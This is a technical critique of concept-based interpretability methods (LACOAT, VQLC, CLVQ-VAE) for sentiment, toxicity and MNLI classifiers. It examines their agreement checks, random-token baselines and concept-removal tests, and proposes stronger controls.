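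A match that confuses two positive concepts leaves the class label unchanged but gives the user the wrong examples to read. The accuracy figures don't separate these errors from confusions between positive and negative concepts. Wrong matches don't affect the agreement check, because Yu and colleagues ran it on training texts, whose concepts were already known from the clustering.

### Memory and k-means

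Ward's criterion compares all pairs of vectors, so doubling the number of vectors roughly quadruples the memory needed. 200,000 vectors form about 20 billion pairs, and storing their distances at eight bytes each would take 160 gigabytes. Dalvi and colleagues put the actual requirement at about 400 gigabytes. In the VQLC experiments, Yu and colleagues found that LACOAT's clustering used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors and failed at larger sizes.

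K-means is the usual way to cluster the vectors with less computation. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors and repeats. On 500,000 vectors from the text-generating model Qwen, k-means took about seven minutes and 17.5 gigabytes of memory. Agglomerative clustering took three and a half hours on only 100,000.

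K-means and Ward's criterion both try to keep vectors close to the mean of their group, but they can divide the same data differently. K-means draws a straight boundary halfway between neighbouring centres, so it cannot follow an irregular group. Yu and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer the agglomerative method. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026), a study of finding recurring words without labels, points out that K-means also tends to form groups of similar size, while a few words in any language are very common and most are rare. Agglomerative clustering recovered the words better in all three languages tested. LACOAT's limit of 20 occurrences removes much of this imbalance for ordinary words, but not for the classification token.

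### Learned codebooks

VQLC, short for Vector Quantized Latent Concept, replaces clustering with a small neural network. The original model stays frozen. An encoder, here meaning a small added network and not BERT itself, adjusts each hidden representation *h* to give a vector *z*. The method then replaces *z* with the nearest of 400 stored vectors, which together form the codebook. A decoder tries to rebuild *h* from that stored vector *e* alone, producing an approximation *ĥ*. Training reduces

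‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + 0.25 · ‖*z* − *e*‖².

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second keeps the adjusted vectors close to their codebook entries. After each batch, every entry moves slightly towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. At the end, all training vectors assigned to the same entry form a concept.

VQLC is similar to k-means, which also minimises a reconstruction error, rebuilding each vector as the centre of its group. If the encoder and decoder left the vectors unchanged, VQLC would amount to k-means on small batches. Because these networks can transform the vectors, two vectors that are far apart in BERT can share a concept if both can be rebuilt from the same entry.

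VQLC also chooses its starting entries differently, picking vectors that are as far apart as possible. It replaces entries that stay unused for 100 training steps with vectors that the current codebook represents badly. Unusual vectors are therefore more likely to get a concept of their own. Matching needs no separate classifier, because a new vector goes through the same encoder and takes the nearest entry, as the training vectors did.

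Because VQLC works in batches, its memory use grows only from 1.9 gigabytes for 10,000 vectors to 2.5 for 500,000. K-means used 17.5 gigabytes, partly because of how the experimenters ran it, since it can also run in batches. To compare the content of the concepts, Yu and colleagues had three language models rank explanations from VQLC, k-means and LACOAT for 50 examples in each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. VQLC had the best average rank in eight combinations, LACOAT in three and k-means in one. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, these rankings measure plausibility, so a removal test is still needed to measure how VQLC's concepts affect predictions.

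Garg and colleagues' CLVQ-VAE changes the definition of a concept further by using two layers. It assigns BERT's layer-8 vectors to codebook entries and trains a decoder to produce the layer-12 vectors from them. A concept is then a group of layer-8 vectors that lead to similar vectors at layer 12. Two vectors for the word "captures" could be close together at layer 8 but belong to different concepts if they lead to different vectors at layer 12.

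The codebook starts from k-means centres. The encoder mixes each original vector with a transformed copy, which makes up at most half of the result. To keep more codebook entries in use during training, the method picks at random from the five nearest entries, favouring closer ones. An entry whose squared distance is larger by 1 is about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen.

The decoder receives the codebook entries, but it can also use the encoder outputs that they replaced. Garg and colleagues gave it access to these original outputs so that the codebook would not have to store low-level detail. A good reconstruction of layer 12 therefore does not prove that the concepts contain the important information, since some of it may have come from the original outputs.

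All these methods assign each vector to exactly one concept. A sparse autoencoder describes a vector as a combination of several features from a large learned set, so the number of concepts depends on how one counts combinations. On a news-classification dataset with a Qwen model, VQLC produced 399 concepts. Grouping words by their strongest autoencoder feature produced 1,834, and grouping them by their five strongest produced 176,251.

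## What a match does and does not show about the attribution

In the last layer of the sentiment models, the most salient representation belonged to a concept with the predicted label for more than 99% of the training texts. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that their attribution step is correct. But high agreement supports the method only if a bad method would have scored lower. They did not measure a bad method's score, though the architecture and their published concept counts give a rough idea of it.

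They also explain low scores differently from high ones. On toxicity, they treat agreement above 98% at the last layer as evidence for the attribution. They explain BERT's 0% on natural language inference by the difficulty of the task, and Llama 2's 44% on toxicity by answers that were hard to read as a label or that its safety filter had blocked. Each explanation may be right, but high scores are weak evidence for the attribution if low scores never count against it.

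### Agreement at the last layer

In a sentiment model, the output layer uses only the classification token's last-layer vector, so every other vector in that layer has zero saliency. Integrated gradients, plain gradients and gradient-times-input on the predicted probability therefore all select the classification token there. A method that gave a random positive score to any vector that affects the output, and zero to the rest, would also select it. These methods could select entirely different words in lower layers and still get the same agreement rate at layer 12.

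This objection follows from the architecture and does not appear in the LACOAT paper, but the paper's figures fit it. The saliency rule and the position rule, which uses no saliency scores, both matched in 99.25% of texts for BERT, 99.27% for RoBERTa and 99.08% for XLM-R.

The last-layer rate therefore measures how well the clusters separate the classification tokens by class. If the check covered all 13,878 training texts, BERT's rate of 99.25% means that about 104 had a classification token in a mixed concept or one with the opposite label. This separation is a finding about fine-tuning, but the rate would be the same whichever of these methods had supplied the scores. A programming error that assigned scores to the wrong positions would lower the rate, but a researcher could find it more easily, without clustering, by checking whether the selected token was the classification token.

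The MNLI results show the problem most clearly, because the selection is equally right for all three encoders but the agreement rates differ greatly.

| Model | Test accuracy | Labelled concepts at layer 12 (of 400) | Agreement at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.00% | 0 | 0% |
| XLM-R | 84.54% | 232 | 90.58% |
| RoBERTa | 87.69% | 328 | 95.22% |

Agreement does not measure the quality of the attribution. If it did, integrated gradients would have failed on every text for BERT and succeeded on nine out of ten for XLM-R, but BERT scores 0% only because none of its concepts passed the 90% threshold.

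The tagging results support the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues report that the saliency rule and the position rule selected the same representation in tagging, so they give one set of figures for both. BERT's agreement rises from 16.81% at layer 0 to 46.74% at layer 5 and 93.95% at layer 12. Since the selected word stayed the same, the rise came from the vectors becoming more organised by tag, not from better attribution.

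Saliency had no role for Llama 2, because the clusters contained only one vector per text. The model's 71% agreement on sentiment at the last layer measures how those vectors group by class.

### The rate for a randomly chosen token

Below the last layer, more than one token can have a non-zero score, so the agreement rate could depend on the attribution. The natural control is a token picked at random from each text. Yu and colleagues did not run this control or estimate its result, but their counts allow a rough calculation.

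Let *p* be the share of tokens that lie in class-labelled concepts, and assume that the model's predictions on the training texts equal the correct labels. A random token then has a probability *p* of lying in a class-labelled concept. More than 90% of the tokens in each such concept come from texts with the concept's label, and the share can be as high as 100%. So

0.9*p* < agreement rate for random tokens ≤ *p*.

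If 80 of every 100 tokens lie in class-labelled concepts, for example, between 72 and 80 of them will match.

The LACOAT tables give the number of labelled concepts but not the number of tokens in them, so the estimates here use the share of labelled concepts as *p*. In XLM-R's layer 10, 349 of the 400 sentiment concepts (87%) have a label, so a random token should match in about 79% to 87% of texts. The most salient token matched in 92.06%. The saliency scores appear to account for only 5 to 14 points of that rate, which makes it weaker support for the attribution than it seems.

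The table applies the same calculation to other layers of the sentiment models.

| Model and layer | Labelled concepts (of 400) | Random token (estimate) | Saliency rule | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 8 | 49 | 11–12% | 4.06% | 0% |
| BERT, 10 | 156 | 35–39% | 99.57% | 99.55% |
| BERT, 12 | 311 | 70–78% | 99.25% | 99.25% |
| RoBERTa, 8 | 141 | 32–35% | 92.84% | 99.11% |
| RoBERTa, 9 | 352 | 79–88% | 99.59% | 98.45% |
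| RoBERTa, 12 | 380 | 86–95% | 99.27% | 99.27% |
| XLM-R, 9 | 89 | 20–22% | 32.63% | 0% |
| XLM-R, 10 | 349 | 79–87% | 92.06% | 0% |
| XLM-R, 11 | 366 | 82–92% | 94.97% | 99.17% |

The most striking case is RoBERTa's last layer, where ordinary words have no effect on the prediction, yet by this estimate a random word would match the predicted label about nine times in ten. A match is therefore not evidence that the model used the vector.

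Random words match so often because attention has spread information about the whole review to most positions. Garg and colleagues learned concepts that group the layer-8 vectors of film reviews. The word "entertainment" belonged to a concept with 91% of its tokens from negative texts when it appeared in a negative review, and to a concept that was 97% positive when it appeared in a positive one. With RoBERTa, the most common concept for 76% of the content words changed with the label of the review. "Entertainment" could therefore match the prediction in both reviews even if the classifier had not used it.

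### What the estimate leaves out

The largest uncertainty is the size of the concepts. If the labelled concepts in XLM-R's layer 10 were on average twice as large as the mixed ones, *p* would be 93% and the range for random tokens would be 84% to 93%, so the observed 92.06% would be no better than chance. If the labelled concepts were half as large as the mixed ones, *p* would fall to 77% and the saliency rule would look better.

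The toxicity results suggest that concept size substantially affects agreement. BERT's agreement was 50.07% at layer 4, 11.30% at layer 5 and 66.21% at layer 6, while the number of labelled concepts barely changed, from 54 to 53 to 63 out of 600. One possible explanation is that the saliency rule often selected the classification token, whose vectors may fill a few large concepts. If the share of non-toxic texts in such a concept falls from 91% to 89%, all its matches disappear.

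The clustered tokens are also an unusual sample of the text. They include every classification token but at most 20 occurrences of each word, so some labelled concepts may contain no ordinary words. A random word could then be less likely to match than the table suggests. Rare words and most occurrences of common words were never clustered. The check used only known cluster memberships, and it is unclear from its description whether reviews whose most salient word was not in a cluster were counted as misses or excluded.

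Prediction errors matter less, because if the model misclassifies 1% of the training texts, the rate for random tokens can change by at most one percentage point.

Even with a better estimate for random tokens, the saliency rule would still need to be compared with always choosing the classification token. In BERT's layer 10, the saliency rule scores about 60 points above the estimate for random tokens, but always choosing the classification token scores 99.55%, almost exactly the same as the saliency rule. The rule may have done well there because it usually selected that token.

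### Low agreement in the lower layers

Yu and colleagues say that agreement is low in the lower layers mainly because these layers have few class-labelled concepts. They are right, so the low figures are not evidence against the attribution. From layer 3 to layer 8, BERT has no positive concepts for a positive prediction to match. The full dataset has about 9,400 positive and 8,600 negative texts. Even a perfect attribution method could therefore match in at most about 48% of cases, and only if the most salient token in every negative text belonged to a negative concept.

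At BERT's layer 8, the saliency rule scores 4.06%, below the estimate of 11% to 12% for random tokens. This does not show that integrated gradients performed worse than chance, because the 49 labelled concepts might be small groups of harsh words, in which case a random token would match much less often than 11% of the time.

The position rule's zeros show that the classification tokens lay in mixed concepts. Yu and colleagues suggest in the LACOAT paper that the rule fails when the most salient word is somewhere other than the position the classifier reads, but this can't explain the zeros because the rule never uses the most salient word.

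At layer 0, the classification token has the same vector in every text, so Ward's criterion merges all of these tokens into one concept without increasing within-cluster variance. That concept contains roughly equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so the agreement rate must be zero. In higher layers, the vectors differ but may still group by something other than sentiment, such as length or subject. Neither case shows how much the classification token contributed to the prediction.

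### Where the two rules diverge

The check does show the layer at which each model's classification tokens begin to cluster by class, which helps in deciding which layer's concepts to show a user. Under the position rule, RoBERTa's sentiment score is 0 up to layer 7 and 99.11% at layer 8. BERT's score is 37.09% at layer 9 and 99.55% at layer 10, while XLM-R's stays at 0 until layer 11, where it is 99.17%.

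The change may be less sudden than it looks. If RoBERTa's classification tokens at layer 7 were in concepts where 85% of the members had the same label, those concepts would all count as mixed, and a small improvement in the next layer could take the score from 0 to nearly 100%. Plotting the average share of the majority label at each layer would show whether the change is gradual.

The layers where the two rules give different results also provide some evidence about the attribution. In XLM-R's layer 10, no classification token matched, so every match under the saliency rule came from another token. One layer later, nearly all the classification tokens matched. This suggests that XLM-R's words became organised by sentiment first and that the classification token then collected the information from them. At layer 10, the saliency scores picked out tokens in the organised part of the space,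 while always choosing the classification token would have produced no matches. This supports the attribution, but only modestly, because random words would probably have matched nearly as often.

The reverse happens at RoBERTa's layer 8, where the position rule scores 99.11% and the saliency rule 92.84%, so the saliency rule must sometimes have selected another token. The lower score doesn't make that choice wrong, because the vector of "captures" could affect the output more than the classification token's vector does, even if "captures" belongs to a mixed concept and the classification token to a positive one. Agreement is higher for the token whose neighbours are more uniform. To find out which token matters more, a researcher has to change each token's vector and see how the prediction changes.

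These comparisons would be easier to interpret with the share of texts, at each layer, in which the saliency rule selects the classification token. If the rule did so in 93% of texts at RoBERTa's layer 8, most of the agreement there would come from a choice that can be made without saliency scores. The 92.84% agreement rate would be much more impressive if the rule selected that token in only 10% of texts, because random tokens would match only about a third of the time.

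### Control tasks for probes

Researchers faced a similar problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's hidden representations. High accuracy might mean that the representations contain the property in an accessible form, or that the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on a control task with meaningless answers. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "film" might always be a verb and "captures" always a comma. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

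They tested this on ELMo, an older network that, like BERT, gives each word a vector that depends on its context. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the control task showed that the first could memorise much more.

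The control also changed which layer looked better. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both the real tags and the random ones.

Subtracting the estimated rate for random tokens has a similar effect on the agreement check. From layer 8 to layer 9, RoBERTa's agreement under the saliency rule rises from 92.84% to 99.59%, but its margin over random tokens falls from about 60 points to between 12 and 20. The subtraction therefore changes which layer better supports the attribution, from layer 9 to layer 8.

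*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes a property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) is more sceptical. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a random task, since the representations may already contain information that helps with it.

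A high match rate for random tokens doesn't mean that the clustering is faulty, because upper-layer vectors contain information about the whole text. If random tokens already match 90% of the time, even perfect attribution can add only 10 points, so a small lead over them doesn't mean that the attribution is poor. The check has little power to distinguish good attribution from bad in that layer.

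### Missing controls

The random-token control would take little extra work because the clusters and their labels already exist. At each layer, a researcher would draw a random token from each text many times and compute the average agreement rate. The draws should include only tokens with a known concept, so that the same restrictions apply to random and salient tokens.

The agreement check should also account for the kind of token. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar confound, token position. It trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes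 in the main analysis did better than this control. A similar precaution for the agreement check would be to report separately the texts in which the saliency rule selects the classification token, and to compare salient words only with other words.

The least salient token is a harder test. If the scores are informative and the influential tokens are the ones organised by class, agreement should fall as saliency falls. If the least salient words match almost as often as the most salient ones, a match is very little evidence about saliency. "Least salient" should mean having the score closest to zero, because a token with a large negative score strongly affects the prediction. At the last layer, this control would use words that cannot have affected the output.

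Shuffling the labels among the training texts would show how many concepts pass the threshold by luck. A researcher would then name the concepts again and count how often a selected token's concept matches its text's shuffled label. Every word in a text has to get the same shuffled label, because words from the same review always share a label. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats a similar shuffle ten times for its probes and averages the results.

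This shuffling control is more reliable than a theoretical baseline. Garg and colleagues report that the majority label accounts for 69% of the tokens in an average RoBERTa concept on film reviews, and compare this with 50% for random assignment. The 50% figure is accurate for large groups, but in random groups of five tokens the majority label would also average 69%. Their concepts are probably much larger than five tokens, so chance is unlikely to explain the result, but shuffling would settle the question.

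The threshold should also be tested. Sharma and colleagues varied it for CodeBERT, an encoder for programming code, after fine-tuning it to recognise programming languages. They matched its 350 clusters to syntactic categories and could label 308 of them at a threshold of 85%, 295 at 90% and 273 at 95%. The share of labelled clusters fell by ten percentage points while the model stayed the same. A similar change in a sentiment model would affect the agreement rate even if the attribution stayed the same.

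Held-out texts would remove a circularity in the existing check. The selected token is a member of the concept, so the label of its own text helped to name that concept. In a concept of ten or fewer members, the 90% rule requires all members to have the same label, so every member must match if the model's predictions are correct. A researcher could avoid the circularity by clustering the training and held-out texts together but naming the concepts only from the training texts. This would also avoid the errors of LACOAT's classifier for new vectors.

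### Wrong predictions

When a prediction is correct, the model's answer and the right answer are the same, so a match cannot show which one the concept goes with. Only wrong predictions can separate the two. The agreement check used training texts, on which a fine-tuned model makes few errors. If BERT misclassified 100 of its 13,878 training texts and the concept failed to match the prediction on all 100, agreement could still be above 99%. On the 2,726 test texts, BERT's accuracy of 94.53% implies about 149 errors, enough to make a separate agreement figure for wrong predictions useful.

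Yu and colleagues asked people to judge 50 explanations and separated the results for correct and wrong predictions, revealing a difference that an average over all 50 would have hidden. ChatGPT's written explanation helped the judges understand the prediction in 16 of the 28 cases where the model was right, but in only 1 of the 22 where it was wrong.

A later human study shows why the separate figures matter. Garg and colleagues showed 14 people word clouds of the concepts behind 19 predictions, about half of which were wrong, and asked the participants to guess what the model had predicted. They guessed correctly 78% of the time with the new method and 54% with LACOAT's clustering. Garg and colleagues conclude that people could recover the model's answer even when it was wrong. But participants would also score 78% overall if they guessed perfectly when the model was right and only about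 54% to 59% of the time when it was wrong, which is not much better than chance.

The check also conflicts with LACOAT's purpose when the model's prediction is wrong. In one tagging example, the model labels "deputy" as a noun where it is an adjective, and the word's vector lies in a concept that mixes nouns and adjectives. Yu and colleagues consider this a useful explanation because it suggests that the model has not learned to separate the two. The attribution was also correct, since it selected the vector that the output layer reads, but the 90% rule would still count the example as a miss.

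## Removing the concept to see whether the prediction changes

In RoBERTa's last layer, an ordinary word probably matches the predicted label about nine times in ten, although it has no effect on the prediction. Counting matches therefore can't distinguish such a word from the classification token, but replacing each vector with zeros can, because the output changes only when the classification token's vector is replaced.

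To test whether a prediction depends on a concept, a researcher can remove the concept's vector from a hidden representation, keep the rest and measure how the output changes. The output should change if the prediction depends on the concept and stay the same if the concept merely occurs alongside the label. But removal can also change the output for other reasons, such as taking away more than the concept or producing a vector unlike any the classifier received in training.

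### Subtraction and projection

A removal test needs one vector to represent the concept. For LACOAT, Yu and colleagues used the mean of the training vectors *r* in the concept *C*:

*m* = (1/|*C*|) Σ *r*.

They then subtracted it from the classification token's vector *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − *m*.

Subtraction takes the same amount away from every text, however much of the concept the text's vector contains. Orthogonal projection, which Garg and colleagues preferred as more targeted, removes only the part of *h* that lies along the concept vector *c*:

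*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *c*) / ‖*c*‖²) *c*.

The result is at right angles to *c*. Doubling the length of *c* or reversing its direction makes no difference.

Suppose the classification vector has only two numbers. The first is about the same for all reviews, and the second rises with the amount of praise. The classifier predicts "positive" if the second number is above zero. One concept contains two reviews, a mildly positive one at (4, 1) and a very positive one at (4, 3), so its mean is (4, 2).

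| Review | Original vector | After subtraction | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild praise | (4, 1) | (0, −1) | (0.4, −0.8) |
| Strong praise | (4, 3) | (0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.8) |

For the mild review, *h* · *c* is 4·4 + 1·2 = 18 and ‖*c*‖² is 20, so projection subtracts 0.9 · (4, 2) = (3.6, 1.8) from *h*.

Both methods turn the mild review negative and leave the other one positive, even though it contains more of the concept. They also remove all or most of the first number, which had nothing to do with sentiment. The published results show signs of both effects.

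### LACOAT's test on RoBERTa

For each text, Yu and colleagues found the concept of the most salient last-layer vector, subtracted that concept's mean vector from the classification token's vector, and ran RoBERTa's own classifier on the result. As a control, they repeated the subtraction with each of five random vectors of the same length as the mean and averaged the results.

| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the concept | Labels changed | Accuracy after random subtraction | Labels changed |
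|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 96.09% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 91.93% | 0.13% |
| MNLI | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 88.12% | 0.55% |

They conclude that the concept vector plays a crucial role in the model's decisions. The test has an advantage over the agreement check because it uses the model's own output. The effects on sentiment and toxicity are far too large to be noise.

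The original accuracies may have been measured on different texts than the other accuracies. On sentiment, random subtraction lowers accuracy by 0.22 points while changing only 0.14% of the labels, which is impossible if both figures come from the same texts. The discrepancy is tiny compared with a 40-point fall.

A more serious problem is that the test may remove almost the entire vector. At the last layer, the most salient vector is the classification token's. Its concept is a group of training vectors chosen for being close to it, and most of them are probably the classification tokens of similar texts. If the group is tight, its mean is almost equal to *h*, and subtracting it leaves almost nothing. The classifier then gives nearly the same scores to every text, so its accuracy on two equally common labels falls to about 50%. This would happen even if the concept had no meaning a person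 could recognise.

The two-number example shows why about half the labels would change even when something is left. Define the margin of a text as the amount by which its "positive" score exceeds its "negative" score:

*g*(*h*) = (*w*₊ − *w*₋) · *h*.

Because *g* is linear, *g*(*h* − *m*) = *g*(*h*) − *g*(*m*), and *g*(*m*) is the average margin of the concept's members. A positive text therefore stays positive only if its margin is above the average for its concept. Roughly half will fall below that average and change label. The same holds for negative texts, with the signs reversed. Any group of positive texts, even a random one, would give this result as long as the new text resembles its members. An extra layer or constant terms in the classifier would change the exact share.

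The results for sentiment and toxicity are close to this prediction. If the reported figures all came from the same texts, removing the concept changed about 44% of the correct sentiment predictions and 49% of the wrong ones. One would expect such similar rates if the outcome depended mainly on whether a text was above or below its group's average.

On MNLI, however, the mean can't have been nearly equal to the classification vector in the respects that matter for the prediction, because what remained after subtracting it must still have contained most of the information about the label. With three equally common labels, a classifier left with almost nothing would be right about a third of the time, and by the margin argument at least half of the predicted labels would change. Instead, accuracy stayed at 82.08% and only 8.83% of predicted labels changed.

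Yu and colleagues suspect that MNLI requires reasoning over two sentences, which spreads the relevant information across several concepts. This is hard to reconcile with RoBERTa's 95.22% agreement rate on MNLI, because if most members of a concept share a class, the concept's mean should reflect that class. Perhaps the MNLI concepts contained many ordinary words as well as classification tokens, which would move the mean away from *h*. The published cluster counts don't separate the two kinds of token.

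Three measurements for each task would help decide between these explanations: the cosine between *h* and *m*, the length of *h* − *m* relative to *h*, and how often the classifier gives each label after removal. If *h* − *m* is very short and nearly every text gets the same label, the sentiment result is weak evidence about the concept. If *h* − *m* is long and the new labels vary, the concept explanation becomes more plausible.

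Yu and colleagues report the removal test only for RoBERTa. The test would be especially interesting for BERT on MNLI, where all last-layer concepts are mixed. If removing a mixed concept changed many predictions, it would show directly that a concept can fail the 90% rule and still contain information the classifier uses.

### Stronger controls

The random control is a very weak baseline. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. If *w* is the direction that separates the two labels, a random vector of the same length as *m* typically shifts the margin by about 3.6% of the largest shift possible for that length. A concept mean with a cosine of 0.5 to *w* would shift it about 14 times as much.

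Real hidden representations occupy a small part of the space and often point in similar directions, so almost any vector built from them, including the mean of every classification token in the training data, would probably have a larger effect than a random one. The random control shows only that RoBERTa's classifier tolerates a disturbance of this length in a direction it hardly uses, not that the damage came from one particular concept.

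Subtracting the mean of another concept with the same label would be a better control. Suppose a set of reviews belongs to a positive concept about acting. If subtracting the mean of a positive concept about camera work changes just as many of their predicted labels, the result depends on what positive reviews have in common, and there is no reason to single out acting in the explanation. Subtracting the mean of a random group of positive classification tokens would test the same point without relying on the clustering.

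Subtracting a concept with the opposite label tests the direction of the effect. In the two-number example, subtracting a negative concept at (4, −2) from the mild review gives (0, 3), which is more positive. If subtracting opposite concepts damages predictions as much as subtracting matching ones, the damage probably comes from removing what all texts share.

The concept and random removals should also take away the same amount of *h*. Projecting out a direction whose cosine with *h* is 0.9 shortens the vector by about 56%, while projecting out a random direction typically shortens it by less than 0.1%. A fair comparison would use random directions with the same cosine to *h* as the concept direction.

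Changing the concept gradually would keep the vector closer to those the classifier was trained on. A researcher could subtract 10% of the mean, then 20%, and record the probability at each step. Another possibility is to replace the concept's mean with that of an opposite concept *m*₋:

*h*′ = *h* − *m* + *m*₋.

For the mild review this gives (4, −3), which keeps the 4 that all reviews share. If the label then changed, it would be much harder to attribute the change to an empty or unfamiliar input. The test would still need the same-label control, which replaces the concept with another positive one and should leave the prediction positive.

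At the last layer, these controls test only the concept, because every attribution method considered so far selects the same classification token there. Testing the attribution as well requires removing the concept at a lower layer, where different tokens can be salient.

### CLVQ-VAE's test at layer 8

Garg and colleagues ran such a test for CLVQ-VAE, which learns concepts that link a lower layer to a higher one. With BERT and RoBERTa, they selected the most salient token of each text, found the concept for its layer-8 vector, and projected that concept's direction out of the classification token's layer-8 vector. They trained a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, to predict the correct label from the unaltered classification vectors, then applied it to the altered ones without retraining. They used this probe instead of passing the altered vectors through layers 9 to 12.

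The test shows whether a probe depends on the direction, which is weaker evidence than a change in the model's own prediction. It doesn't account for the model's later layers, which could recover the lost information from the other tokens. The test also takes the concept from the vector of the most salient word, such as "captures", but removes it at the classification token. A more direct test would alter the vector of "captures" itself and run the remaining four layers.

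Garg and colleagues used better controls than LACOAT did. Besides removing a random direction, they removed the directions of five other learned concepts from each text and averaged the results. The table gives the probe's accuracy on film reviews, toxic comments and AG News, a set of news texts with four topics. The last column gives the average cosine between pairs of concept vectors. For Qwen, the sentence vector is the average over all tokens at layer 32.

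| Model and task | Original | Random direction | Other concepts | Salient concept | Cosine between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, toxicity | 89.95% | 89.95% | 86.06% | 73.72% | 0.312 |
| BERT, films | 82.48% | 82.37% | 77.64% | 53.11% | 0.479 |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | 91.21% | 91.21% | 88.86% | 61.27% | 0.575 |
| BERT, news | 74.58% | 74.33% | 73.65% | 64.92% | 0.597 |
| Qwen, films | 87.27% | 87.51% | 70.59% | 61.13% | 0.684 |
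| Qwen, news | 88.75% | 88.83% | 71.40% | 75.36% | 0.687 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 83.12% | 83.63% | 65.22% | 58.09% | 0.719 |
| RoBERTa, films | 87.77% | 81.90% | 61.97% | 5.94% | 0.751 |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.75% | 68.75% | 28.63% | 9.92% | 0.906 |

In eight of the nine cases, removing the salient concept did more damage than removing other concepts. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of concept matters. The exception is Qwen on news, where removing other concepts did slightly more damage.

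The other concepts also show that a random direction can be a misleading comparison. On film reviews with RoBERTa, removing a random direction caused a loss of 5.9 points, while removing an unrelated concept caused a loss of 25.8. The loss from removing unrelated concepts closely follows the cosine column. It is below 5 points in the four cases where the average cosine is under 0.6. In the other five, it rises with every increase in cosine, from 16.7 points to 44.1.

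A likely reason is that concepts with high cosines share a large common direction, which the sentence vectors probably contain too. Removing any one concept then removes most of this direction and leaves the probe with vectors unlike those it was trained on. Nine cases are too few to prove this, but it would explain why removing an irrelevant concept can cause so much damage.

Removing the salient concept lowered the scores of RoBERTa's probes by 81.8 points on films, 29.9 on toxicity and 62.8 on news, compared with 29.4, 16.2 and 9.7 for BERT's. Part of this difference may arise because RoBERTa's concepts point in more similar directions than BERT's on all three tasks. The models also differ in how far they have organised the classification token by layer 8. Under the position rule, RoBERTa's sentiment agreement is already 99.11% at that layer, while BERT's is still 0. The removal results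 therefore compare the models at the same layer number but at different stages of processing, and they don't show that RoBERTa relies more on individual concepts than BERT does.

### When accuracy falls below chance

With RoBERTa on film reviews, removing the concept lowers the probe's accuracy from 87.77% to 5.94%, which Garg and colleagues report as a relative drop of 93.2%. They count lower accuracy as a sign of a more faithful concept. But if removal had simply erased the sentiment from the vector, accuracy would have been around 50%, as with random guessing. At 5.94% the probe is wrong almost every time, so the altered vectors still separate positive from negative reviews, but with the labels reversed.

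Projection can cause such a reversal when the concept vector points more strongly towards a label than the sentence vector does. Suppose a salient word belongs to a positive concept with direction (1, 1). Projection changes the mildly positive review from (4, 1) to (1.5, −1.5) and the very positive one from (4, 3) to (0.5, −0.5), so both become negative. A negative review at (4, −1) with a salient concept at (1, −1) becomes (1.5, 1.5), which is positive. All three labels are wrong, although projection removed only part of each vector.

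Removing the positive concept (1, 1) from the negative review gives (2.5, −2.5), which is still negative. A concept therefore reverses the label only when it is associated with the text's own class. This makes the average over other concepts hard to interpret. RoBERTa's 61.97% on films could mean that they all did moderate damage, or that about a third did as much damage as the salient concept and the rest did none. The sampling favoured concepts far from the salient one, so it may have included relatively few with the same label. Separate results for same-label and opposite-label concepts would show whether the salient concept is special or whether any positive concept reverses a positive review.

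Reversing all the probe's answers after removal would give an accuracy of 94.06%, higher than the 87.77% it achieved on the original vectors. The altered vectors may therefore contain information about the labels that the original classification vectors did not. Removing one fixed direction from every text's vector couldn't add such information, but the test removes a different direction for each text, and it chooses that direction using the model's own prediction and the salient word's vector. Some of CLVQ-VAE's concepts occur almost entirely with one label, so the choice of direction can reveal the label.

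The results at layer 4 support this interpretation. With RoBERTa on film reviews, the probe's accuracy was only 53.74% before removal, close to guessing, and rose to 70.69% afterwards. Garg and colleagues suggest that removal got rid of noisy or redundant features, which is possible, but it is hard to see how a probe that had learned so little could improve so much with less information. On toxicity, accuracy fell from 76.92% to 17.34%. Swapping the probe's answers after removal would give 82.66%, again higher than before removal.

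A researcher could avoid this leak by removing the same concept from every text, whatever its label, and comparing texts where the concept was salient with texts where it wasn't. A control that tests the attribution itself should use the concept of another word in the same review. If "captures" is more important than "town", removing the concept of "captures" should change the prediction more. The published control uses concepts from the whole dataset, and all the methods compared use the same salient token, so the experiment can't show whether integrated gradients picked the right word.

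Across four models and three tasks, CLVQ-VAE gave the lowest accuracy after concept removal in 5 of 12 cases. Clustering came first in three, a single-layer version of CLVQ-VAE in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each. The comparison favors reversal over erasure, so this count is a doubtful ranking of the concepts' faithfulness. The sparse autoencoders also removed ten directions at once, but this doesn't explain all their success. On the news task with BERT, removing only one direction from the autoencoder that links two layers still lowered accuracy to 30.72%, compared with 64.92% for CLVQ-VAE.

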